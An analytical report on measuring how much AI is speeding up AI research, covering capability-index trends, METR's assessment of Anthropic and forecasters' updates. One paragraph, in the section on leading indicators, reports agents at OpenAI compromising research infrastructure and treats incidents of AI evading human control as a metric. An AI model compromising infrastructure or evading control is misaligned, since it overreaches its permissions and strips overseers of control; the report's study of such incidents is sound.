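A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because models that once failed nearly every question eventually answer nearly all of them. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so harder ones can take over as models master the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In its basic form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

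p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. If *a* is 0.1, two imaginary models would score as follows.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score of a model at 150 | Score of a model at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 99% |
| 140 | 73% | 88% |
| 150 | 50% | 73% |
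| 160 | 27% | 50% |

In practice, researchers know the scores and use software to find the values of C, D and a that fit them best. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's internal version, AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

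The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not 7% better than one at 150. The pace of progress is the number of points models gain in a year, and a straight line means that pace is steady. Even a steady pace is fast on this scale. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

### Looking for a bend

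To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, this ratio was either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two lines. A year of progress at the new pace would therefore equal either less than two years at the old pace or more than four.

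When there are only a few recent models and one of them is unusually good, the estimated pace of progress depends heavily on which models are included. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and the first four score 130, 136, 142 and 148, a pace of 12 points a year. The fifth scores 160. A line from the fourth model to the fifth rises at 24 points a year, twice the old pace. With the same scores, a line from the third model to the fifth rises at 18 points a year, or 1.5 times the old pace.

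The sixth model's score would help more than a better choice of break. If it scored 166, the pace would be back to 12 points a year and the fifth model would look like a one-time jump. If it scored 172, the faster pace would have lasted.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's score, says the score may reflect a one-time jump. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new class, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic also trained it with more computing power than its usual trend would predict, later models might improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, which would inflate its index.

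To avoid reading too much into a single bend, Epoch AI fits seven trend shapes to the same scores. One is a straight line. Another uses one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for all other models. A third allows one bend, but only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The other four are curves that steepen gradually, such as a quadratic or an exponential. If several shapes fit about equally well, the data can't show when progress sped up, and may not show whether it did.

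### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By autumn Anthropic had more models to add to the line, including some it had never released. It invited METR to examine them, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with its employees.

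METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. It relies on donations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything not already public. METR saw scores for the unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

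Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that an unreleased model can have a place on the timeline because METR had the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This date exists even if the public never gets the model. It is also more useful than the public release date for studying a feedback loop, since a model can help build its successor as soon as staff have it.

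In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay reads a recent pace of about 29 points a year from METR's graph, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. At the recent pace, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies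 do.

The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

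However, a jump and a faster pace can both have happened. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay, had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give staff time to make use of the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These are informal refits of a published graph, but they show how a jump can account for some of the apparent acceleration in a simple two-line fit.

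METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. The comparison is with the average pace over those nineteen months, although the Associated Press described the finding as development twice as fast as a year earlier.

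Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't tell how METR dealt with limits such as experiment compute.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A cause that was already at work before October 2025 can explain the upward bend only if it grew stronger. Training runs had been getting larger for years, and their growth is part of the old slope. Growth at the same rate would have kept adding about the same number of points a year, so training compute would have had to start growing faster to bend the line. METR had the company's records and was confident that its growth had not sped up.

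This makes the speedup in research larger than the speedup in progress. Suppose larger training runs supplied a third of the old pace, as Greenblatt assumes, or about 5 of the 15 points a year, and better methods supplied the other 10. If training runs still supply 5 points of the new total of 29, better methods now supply 24, or 2.4 times as many as before.

METR could not dismiss other causes as easily. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers' comments that METR quoted mentioned hiring. Another researcher said that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of coding, and that researchers now tested far more ideas with AI's help. Neither researcher gave a number, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

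METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 15% to 20% speedup fits that timing. When he gave it in February 2026, the fitted line had already been rising at nearly twice the old pace for about four months, and a speedup of that size could hardly have caused most of the increase.

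The straight line after October 2025 is an average, though, so the pace may have risen gradually. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The index includes too few models to show whether the pace changed suddenly in October or gradually over the following year.

Newsroom America reported that, according to METR's study, AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but this merges an estimate of how much progress sped up with an estimate of AI's share of the increase. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it from 1 to 1.8. Greenblatt's formulas then give how much faster research staff would have to work without AI to produce the same effect.

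| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace with AI's share of the increase only | Serial labour acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a higher figure by similar reasoning. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that methods are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour acceleration is the square of that, or 4 to 9. After months of faster progress, researchers have also used up more of the easy ideas, so they need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough estimate is 10, though substantially higher or lower figures are also plausible.

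Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff may again have had their current tasks in mind, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Under Greenblatt's formulas, a true labour acceleration of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of the range that would not have surprised METR.

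### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

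METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was literally correct by that indicator, but a reader could reasonably have imagined anything from 1.2 to 1.9. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, since nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

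Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its own assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer measured further improvement.

As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for its threshold of dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the acceleration. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR, in its review of the August report, thought it plausible that models in use in July had crossed it.

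Part of this disagreement comes from different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what the same staff would have achieved without AI. METR's figure of 2 compares recent progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If AI caused 80% of METR's increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's August wording even though the overall pace had doubled.

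The safety threshold uses a third comparison, with the fastest sustained rate of the past. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier stretch had a rate of, for example, 18 points a year, above the average of 15, a pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times the earlier rate.

### What the index can miss

In the table of imaginary models, the same 10-point improvement raises the score on a medium benchmark from 50% to 73% but on the easiest one only from 98% to 99%. If most benchmarks are that easy for the newest models, a few wrong answer keys or lucky guesses can change a score as much as a real improvement does. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the latest scores less certain. The resulting errors could just as easily hide a real acceleration as create the appearance of one.

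New benchmarks solve this problem but create another. Researchers often design them around what current models fail at, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. dprkay suggests that this process might push the trend in index scores towards a straight line. A change in how quickly researchers write hard tests could then look like a change in how quickly models improve.

The index also covers only tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks METR added in November. A model could improve twice as fast on the index while improving much more slowly at the judgment research depends on.

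Progress on checkable tasks still matters because research includes many of them. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described only "signs of life" of such contributions. The assessment mainly describes people who do research faster with AI's help.

A more basic objection is that outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive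 details. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Even a reader who saw all the evidence could disagree with the figure of 2 or the guess of 80%. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

METR disclosed several weaknesses in the process. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

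However, METR's team does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that it had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report without revealing it to competitors.

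### What else companies could measure

In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) asked the company to publish more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the models do. An index rises only once researchers have turned better methods into a finished model, which can take months. Records of how a company does its research can show a change sooner, but they measure progress less directly, and the company can influence them more easily.

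OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would mean very different things for research.

The level of the share of research chips running coding agents would be more informative than its growth. A chip can't run an experiment while it runs an agent, so a company that gives agents a fifth of its research chips presumably thinks they are worth the experiments it gives up. This makes the share harder to inflate than a usage rate. But a company could still inflate it by running agents on chips that would otherwise sit idle, or by counting experiments that agents launch as agent use. The share would also rise if a new agent used more computing for the same work, and fall if agents became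 more efficient.

**Spending on agents compared with staff.** If AI is taking over research work, spending should shift from salaries to computing. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher used agents worth more than $600 a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson estimates the recent growth rate of this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year of monthly doublings would multiply spending about 4,000-fold, so the trend can't last long, and nobody thinks research is speeding up nearly that fast.

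OpenAI sets the prices behind these figures. If it halved them, its researchers' measured spending would halve even though they did the same work. dprkay guesses that the agents might cost OpenAI a tenth of the listed price. The ratio of a company's total computing spending to its salaries doesn't depend on list prices, but it also rises when the company just enlarges its training runs.

**Agent hours.** OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so a single agent running around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day. Staff could raise the figure by leaving agents running overnight on unimportant tasks. The figure measures how much AI labour is available, but it is weak evidence of how useful that labour is.

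**Where researchers spend their time.** In November, OpenAI included researchers' use of time among its published measures. This could show which part of the work now limits research. If researchers spent much less time writing code and much more waiting for experiments, faster coding would do little more to speed up research. If they spent most of their time directing agents, the agents would be doing much of the work researchers used to do. But researchers have to sort their own hours into categories, and a company that wanted to appear less automated could count an hour of checking an agent's results as "analysis". Outside auditors could compare a sample of the reported hours with calendars and computer records.

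**Experiments per researcher** at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, but that its computing power also grew a lot. Researchers can also split one experiment into ten small ones, just as developers can split pull requests. Counting only experiments above a fixed size and dividing by the compute available would partly correct for these problems, but would still not capture the benefit of an AI that helps researchers avoid pointless experiments.

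**How often agents need help.** OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A fall in that share would be good evidence that agents were saving more of researchers' time. Researchers choose the tasks, though, and could improve the numbers by giving agents easier ones. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and these may include many of the open-ended tasks that agents do worst on.

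**Requests for help from colleagues.** Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This is evidence that AI has relieved a real bottleneck. Staff had little reason to manipulate these counts because nobody had treated them as a measure of progress. If a company published them as one, managers could lower them by discouraging people from asking for help.

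Incidents in which AI evades human control would show whether a company can still supervise the research it has handed over to AI, though they don't measure the speed of that research. They can also slow research. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A company could report fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully, so the count is useful only if the company also reports how much agent activity it monitors.

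**Revenue.** Customers have to pay for models, so revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it can appear to accelerate for reasons unrelated to research. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

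Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 222.5, then about 1,429. Its annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A capability index that follows the best model from any company can steepen for the same reason, when a company that has been improving faster all along takes the lead.

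## How forecasters should weigh each kind of evidence

Forecasters can use six kinds of number to estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development. None of them measures the speedup directly, so the table lists what forecasters must correct and convert before using each one.

| Evidence | Quantity measured | Likely direction of error | How fast it dates | Conversion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
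| Usage rate | Share of people, code or work that involves AI | Too high if read as time saved; too low near 100%, where further gains don't register | Within months | Time saved per task, then every later step |
| Randomized trial | Time saved on the tasks in the trial | Too low for recent tools, because people hold back the tasks that suit AI best; uncertain for other kinds of work | Often out of date on publication | From the trial's tasks to a whole job, and from old tools to current ones |
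| Self-report | The gain people believe they get | Usually too high, especially if they think of their current tasks | Within months for the level, more slowly for the trend | From believed gain to true gain, then from one person to the company |
| Time horizon | Length of task that AI completes alone half the time | Too high for messy work; too low for big tasks that are easy to check | Recently doubling about every 3.6 months | Time spent instructing and checking, and how much real work resembles the tests |
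| Code volume | Lines of code per person | Too high if read as productivity | Within a quarter | Wordiness, the time people used to spend coding, and how well code replaces other work |
| Index slope | Change in how fast models improve, from all causes | Uncertain; too high if credited entirely to AI | Slowly, but it averages over many months | AI's share of the change |

Each conversion from a measurement to the quantity being forecast adds uncertainty, so a number that requires few conversions deserves more weight than an equally precise number that requires many. To get from a usage rate to the pace of progress, a forecaster has to estimate time saved, value and research progress. An index slope already measures the pace, so the forecaster only has to judge how much of it is due to AI. But a staff survey is a more direct source on how productive researchers have become, because inferring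 research labour from an index slope relies on Greenblatt's exponents, which are guesses.

Applying a single correction to the time horizons from METR's tests can leave them too short for some tasks and too long for others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tests, but only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests would manage 240-hour tasks when the work is easy and cheap to check, but only four- to six-hour tasks among the internal ones. Greenblatt had expected the first ratio to be about 4 and counts this as a clear mistake.

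Old evidence also needs correcting for its age. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much AI speeds up coding at leading companies. In Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. At that rate, an uplift of 1.2 in November 2025 would become about 2.1 a year later. A forecaster could fully accept an uplift of 1.2, about the best result in METR's second trial, and still believe that AI now doubles coding speed.

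### What forecasters did with the evidence

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether the pace of AI progress would triple. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. The pace would count as tripled if some two-year period before 2029 brought as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

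The forecasters then said how hypothetical findings would change these answers. When they supposed that AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' rose only to 20.5%. The superforecasters' odds rose from about 1:11.5 to about 1:4.6, so they treated the finding as about 2.5 times as likely in a world where progress triples as in one where it doesn't, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The specialists' ratio was 1.03, though medians of such small groups can hide larger individual changes.

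Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027. AI writing 90% of code is weak evidence for the same reason. Anyone who saw Anthropic report more than 80% in May could expect 90% by autumn, whether or not research was speeding up.

The tripling question is still open. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had doubled compared with 2024 and 2025. Todd reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in its index from early 2024, so twice that pace could be more than twice the 2018–2024 average, and therefore closer to a tripling. But the question also requires the faster pace to last for two years.

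Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in April that a true serial labour acceleration of 4 would bring his median date for automated coding much closer. It would also cut the wait for a later milestone he calls AI R&D parity from five years to two and a half. Almost all of this change would come from learning AI was already further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. For him, then, uplift is mainly evidence of how capable AI has become, and it can shorten a forecast even when limited computing power keeps it from speeding up progress much.

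On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed more than 100 hours.

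She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest tasks at least once, and she found it implausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

Nobody can fairly score either her January forecast or her later correction, because the test stopped working before the year was over. In June, METR could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 on its older software tasks. Its November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January median, but it comes from new, harder tasks and covers only public models, so it doesn't show that the first forecast was right and the correction was a mistake. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, that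 leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecast about a benchmark therefore needs a rule for what happens if models exceed the range it can measure.

The AI Futures Project has a longer record of revisions. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then.

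In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of new time-horizon data. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their medians spanned more than two years even though the three had worked on the same model and seen the same evidence.

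METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed all of their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it implies AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

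Their result depends on the method as well as the evidence. Extrapolating self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, the latest date of any method they tried, even though self-reports usually exaggerate. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match an AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November, and a later date if those histories must also match a pace of 1.2 in May. They published five days after METR and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

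The episode also shows the limits of public evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the acceleration is visible only if you count the companies' unreleased models.

### How large a discount?

People often cite METR's first trial as a reason to discount what staff report. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their task time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84. A forecaster who wants to apply the same error to Anthropic's self-reported uplift of 4 has to decide what form the error takes.

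| Assumed error | Anthropic's 4 becomes |
|---|---|
| People overstate their uplift by the same amount, 0.41 | 3.6 |
| People overstate their uplift by the same factor, 1.49 | 2.7 |
| People report gains when there are none | 1 or less |

All three rules fit the trial's results. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is the self-report divided by 2.6. That is a larger discount than either of the first two rules gives, so it needs other evidence to support it. Anthropic and METR provide some, as both found exaggeration when they checked individual claims.

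The argument against heavily discounting reported gains is that the trial tested tools from early 2025. A forecaster who treats every reported gain as imaginary also can't learn from later surveys, because the corrected estimate would stay at 1 (no speedup) even if the true uplift rose to 5.

Discounting self-reports can change how a forecaster explains a jump in capability, as Todd's analysis from spring 2026 shows. Todd doubted the self-reported uplift of 4, partly because of METR's trial, and preferred an estimate of about 1.6. That was too small to explain Mythos Preview's jump in capability, so Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was more likely than a feedback loop. METR later found that Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before, and the models after Mythos Preview stayed above the old trend. But Todd may still have been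 right about Mythos Preview itself, since METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

Kokotajlo avoids some of this dispute by using the trend in self-reports. According to Lifland and colleagues' August update, the coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months, or about every 3.5 months after allowing for Mythos Preview being above trend. If staff always report twice their true gain, the growth rate is still correct.

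The reported growth rate would be too high if staff exaggerated more in the second survey than in the first. Suppose they reported twice their true gain in the first survey and four times their true gain in the second. The true uplift would then have risen from 1.125 to 1.75. The second figure is close to Greenblatt's estimate, but the gain above 1 would still have grown sixfold, doubling every 2.7 months. A forecaster can therefore discount the reported level heavily and still expect rapid growth.

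Kokotajlo settled on 2 for the present coding uplift. He treated 1.04 from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considered Anthropic's figure of 4 and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labour. He assumed that AI can take over coding when the uplift reaches 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, would then have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the uplift reaches 20 in May 2028.

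The choice of discount moves the date by as much as a year. With the same formula, starting from 1.2 instead of 2 gives about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives about September 2027. Keeping the 2 but shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months moves the date by six months, to November 2027.

### Testing the spring estimates

METR's November figure is a partial check on the earlier estimates. Combining METR's figures with Greenblatt's constants earlier in this report gave an AI-driven pace of about 1.8 and a serial labour acceleration of about 4.2.

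| Estimate | Period | Labour acceleration | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll | March 2026 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa | Spring 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| METR, counting only AI's share | October 2026 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The first three rows start with an estimate of labour or individual output and convert it to a pace, and the last row does the reverse. The estimates describe different months, and Anthropic's models improved a lot between them, so METR's figure doesn't necessarily confirm the staff poll or refute Greenblatt.

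Forecasters can allow for this by working back from 4.2. The labour acceleration in April was about 2.4 if the gain doubled every five months, or about 2.0 if it doubled every 3.5 months. Both figures suggest that the poll was too high and Greenblatt's estimate too low. The poll could be right only if the gain barely grew between March and October, although staff's own estimates rose to about 12. Greenblatt could be right only if the gain doubled every 2.4 months.

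That second possibility is plausible. In one of the cases that Lifland and colleagues modelled in November, AI progress is 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast six months later. Under Greenblatt's constants, those figures correspond to labour accelerations of about 1.6 and 3.7, which would make his April estimate about right. The growth rates used to work back from 4.2 are also unreliable, because they cover only coding and come partly from the disputed self-reports.

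The 4.2 is uncertain too. It runs from 1.7 to 9.3 across METR's range for the pace. With METR's central figure, a labour exponent of 0.7 gives 3.1 and an exponent of 0.3 gives 14. How the increase is split also matters. Lifland and colleagues get 1.7 from METR's figures where simple arithmetic gives 1.8, perhaps because they took 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1.74.

The true figure would be lower if models are improving more slowly at research judgment than on the well-specified tasks in the index. It would be higher after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra did to reach about 10.

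Forecasts of uplift in late 2026 were less accurate than estimates of uplift in spring. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In July, Kwa guessed in a note for METR that AI might double the speed of Anthropic's research in the next year or so. By Greenblatt's formulas, METR's figure implies that AI had already made research about 2.2 times as fast by October. These errors and the AI Futures Project's 4% are in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters underestimated growth more than they misjudged the level in spring.

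Forecasts of fast progress have sometimes been wrong. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months was too early even for Anthropic as a whole, and *AI 2027* forecast far too much uplift for the start of 2026.

### One update from start to finish

A forecaster in autumn 2026 might want to estimate how much AI is speeding up overall progress at Anthropic. For simplicity, the forecaster considers only three speedups, 1.1x, 1.4x and 1.8x, and gives them prior probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%. Under Greenblatt's constants, these speedups correspond to labour accelerations of about 1.3x, 2.4x and 4.2x.

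The forecaster then learns that AI writes 90% of the code, that staff report an uplift of 4, and that the capability index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. For each finding, the forecaster estimates how likely it would be if each answer were true. The likelihoods below are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Finding | If the true pace is 1.1 | If it is 1.4 | If it is 1.8 |
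|---|---|---|---|
| 90% code share | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Self-report of about 4 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Index slope of about 1.9 | 5% | 15% | 40% |

The code share is about equally likely in every column because AI can write nearly all the code whether or not that saves much time. The self-report is less likely if the true pace is 1.1, since staff would have to report about three times their true uplift. It is no more likely at 1.8 than at 1.4, because if the true labour acceleration were 4.2 and staff exaggerated as usual, they would probably have reported more than 4.

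A slope of 1.9 would be surprising if AI contributed only 1.1. Something else would have to supply most of the acceleration, and METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute. The forecaster still allows that hiring, an unusually slow earlier period or errors in the index could help explain the slope.

To update, the forecaster multiplies each probability by the likelihood in its column, then rescales the three results so they add up to 100%. For the code share, the products are 0.30, 0.245 and 0.12, which add up to 0.665. Dividing each by 0.665 gives the second row below.

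| | Pace of 1.1 | Pace of 1.4 | Pace of 1.8 | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 35% | 15% | 1.31 |
| After the code share | 45% | 37% | 18% | 1.34 |
| After the self-report | 29% | 48% | 23% | 1.41 |
| After the index slope | 8% | 40% | 52% | 1.58 |

The index slope moves the estimate most. It is eight times as likely at a pace of 1.8 as at 1.1, while the self-report is twice as likely and the code share 1.3 times. The order of the findings does not affect the final row. With the slope alone, the average would already be 1.52.

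The result depends on the forecaster's prior and on how much they trust the slope. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, so a sceptic might choose likelihoods of 15%, 20% and 25% instead. The final average would be 1.45, with a 30% chance of 1.8. Someone who began with a prior of 60%, 36% and 4%, which gives a high pace about as little probability as the AI Futures Project's boldest model did, would finish with only a 21% chance of 1.8. The project's forecasters changed their estimates much more than that, partly because such a surprising result gave them reason to doubt the model that had produced their prior.

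### Counting the same evidence twice

METR's assessment reached the public through its own post, an Associated Press story, newsletters and blogs. If the forecaster in the example treated one of these accounts as a second finding and multiplied by the slope's likelihoods again, the chance of 1.8 would rise from 52% to 77% and the average pace from 1.58 to 1.70, even though nothing new had happened at Anthropic.

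Duplicates are harder to spot among expert estimates. Todd took his 1.6 from Greenblatt. Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's 1.7 for his 2, and partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland for his growth rate. Cotra's 10 and the AI Futures Project's 1.7 both start from METR's assessment. A forecaster who averaged these four estimates and Greenblatt's own would mostly be averaging Greenblatt and METR.

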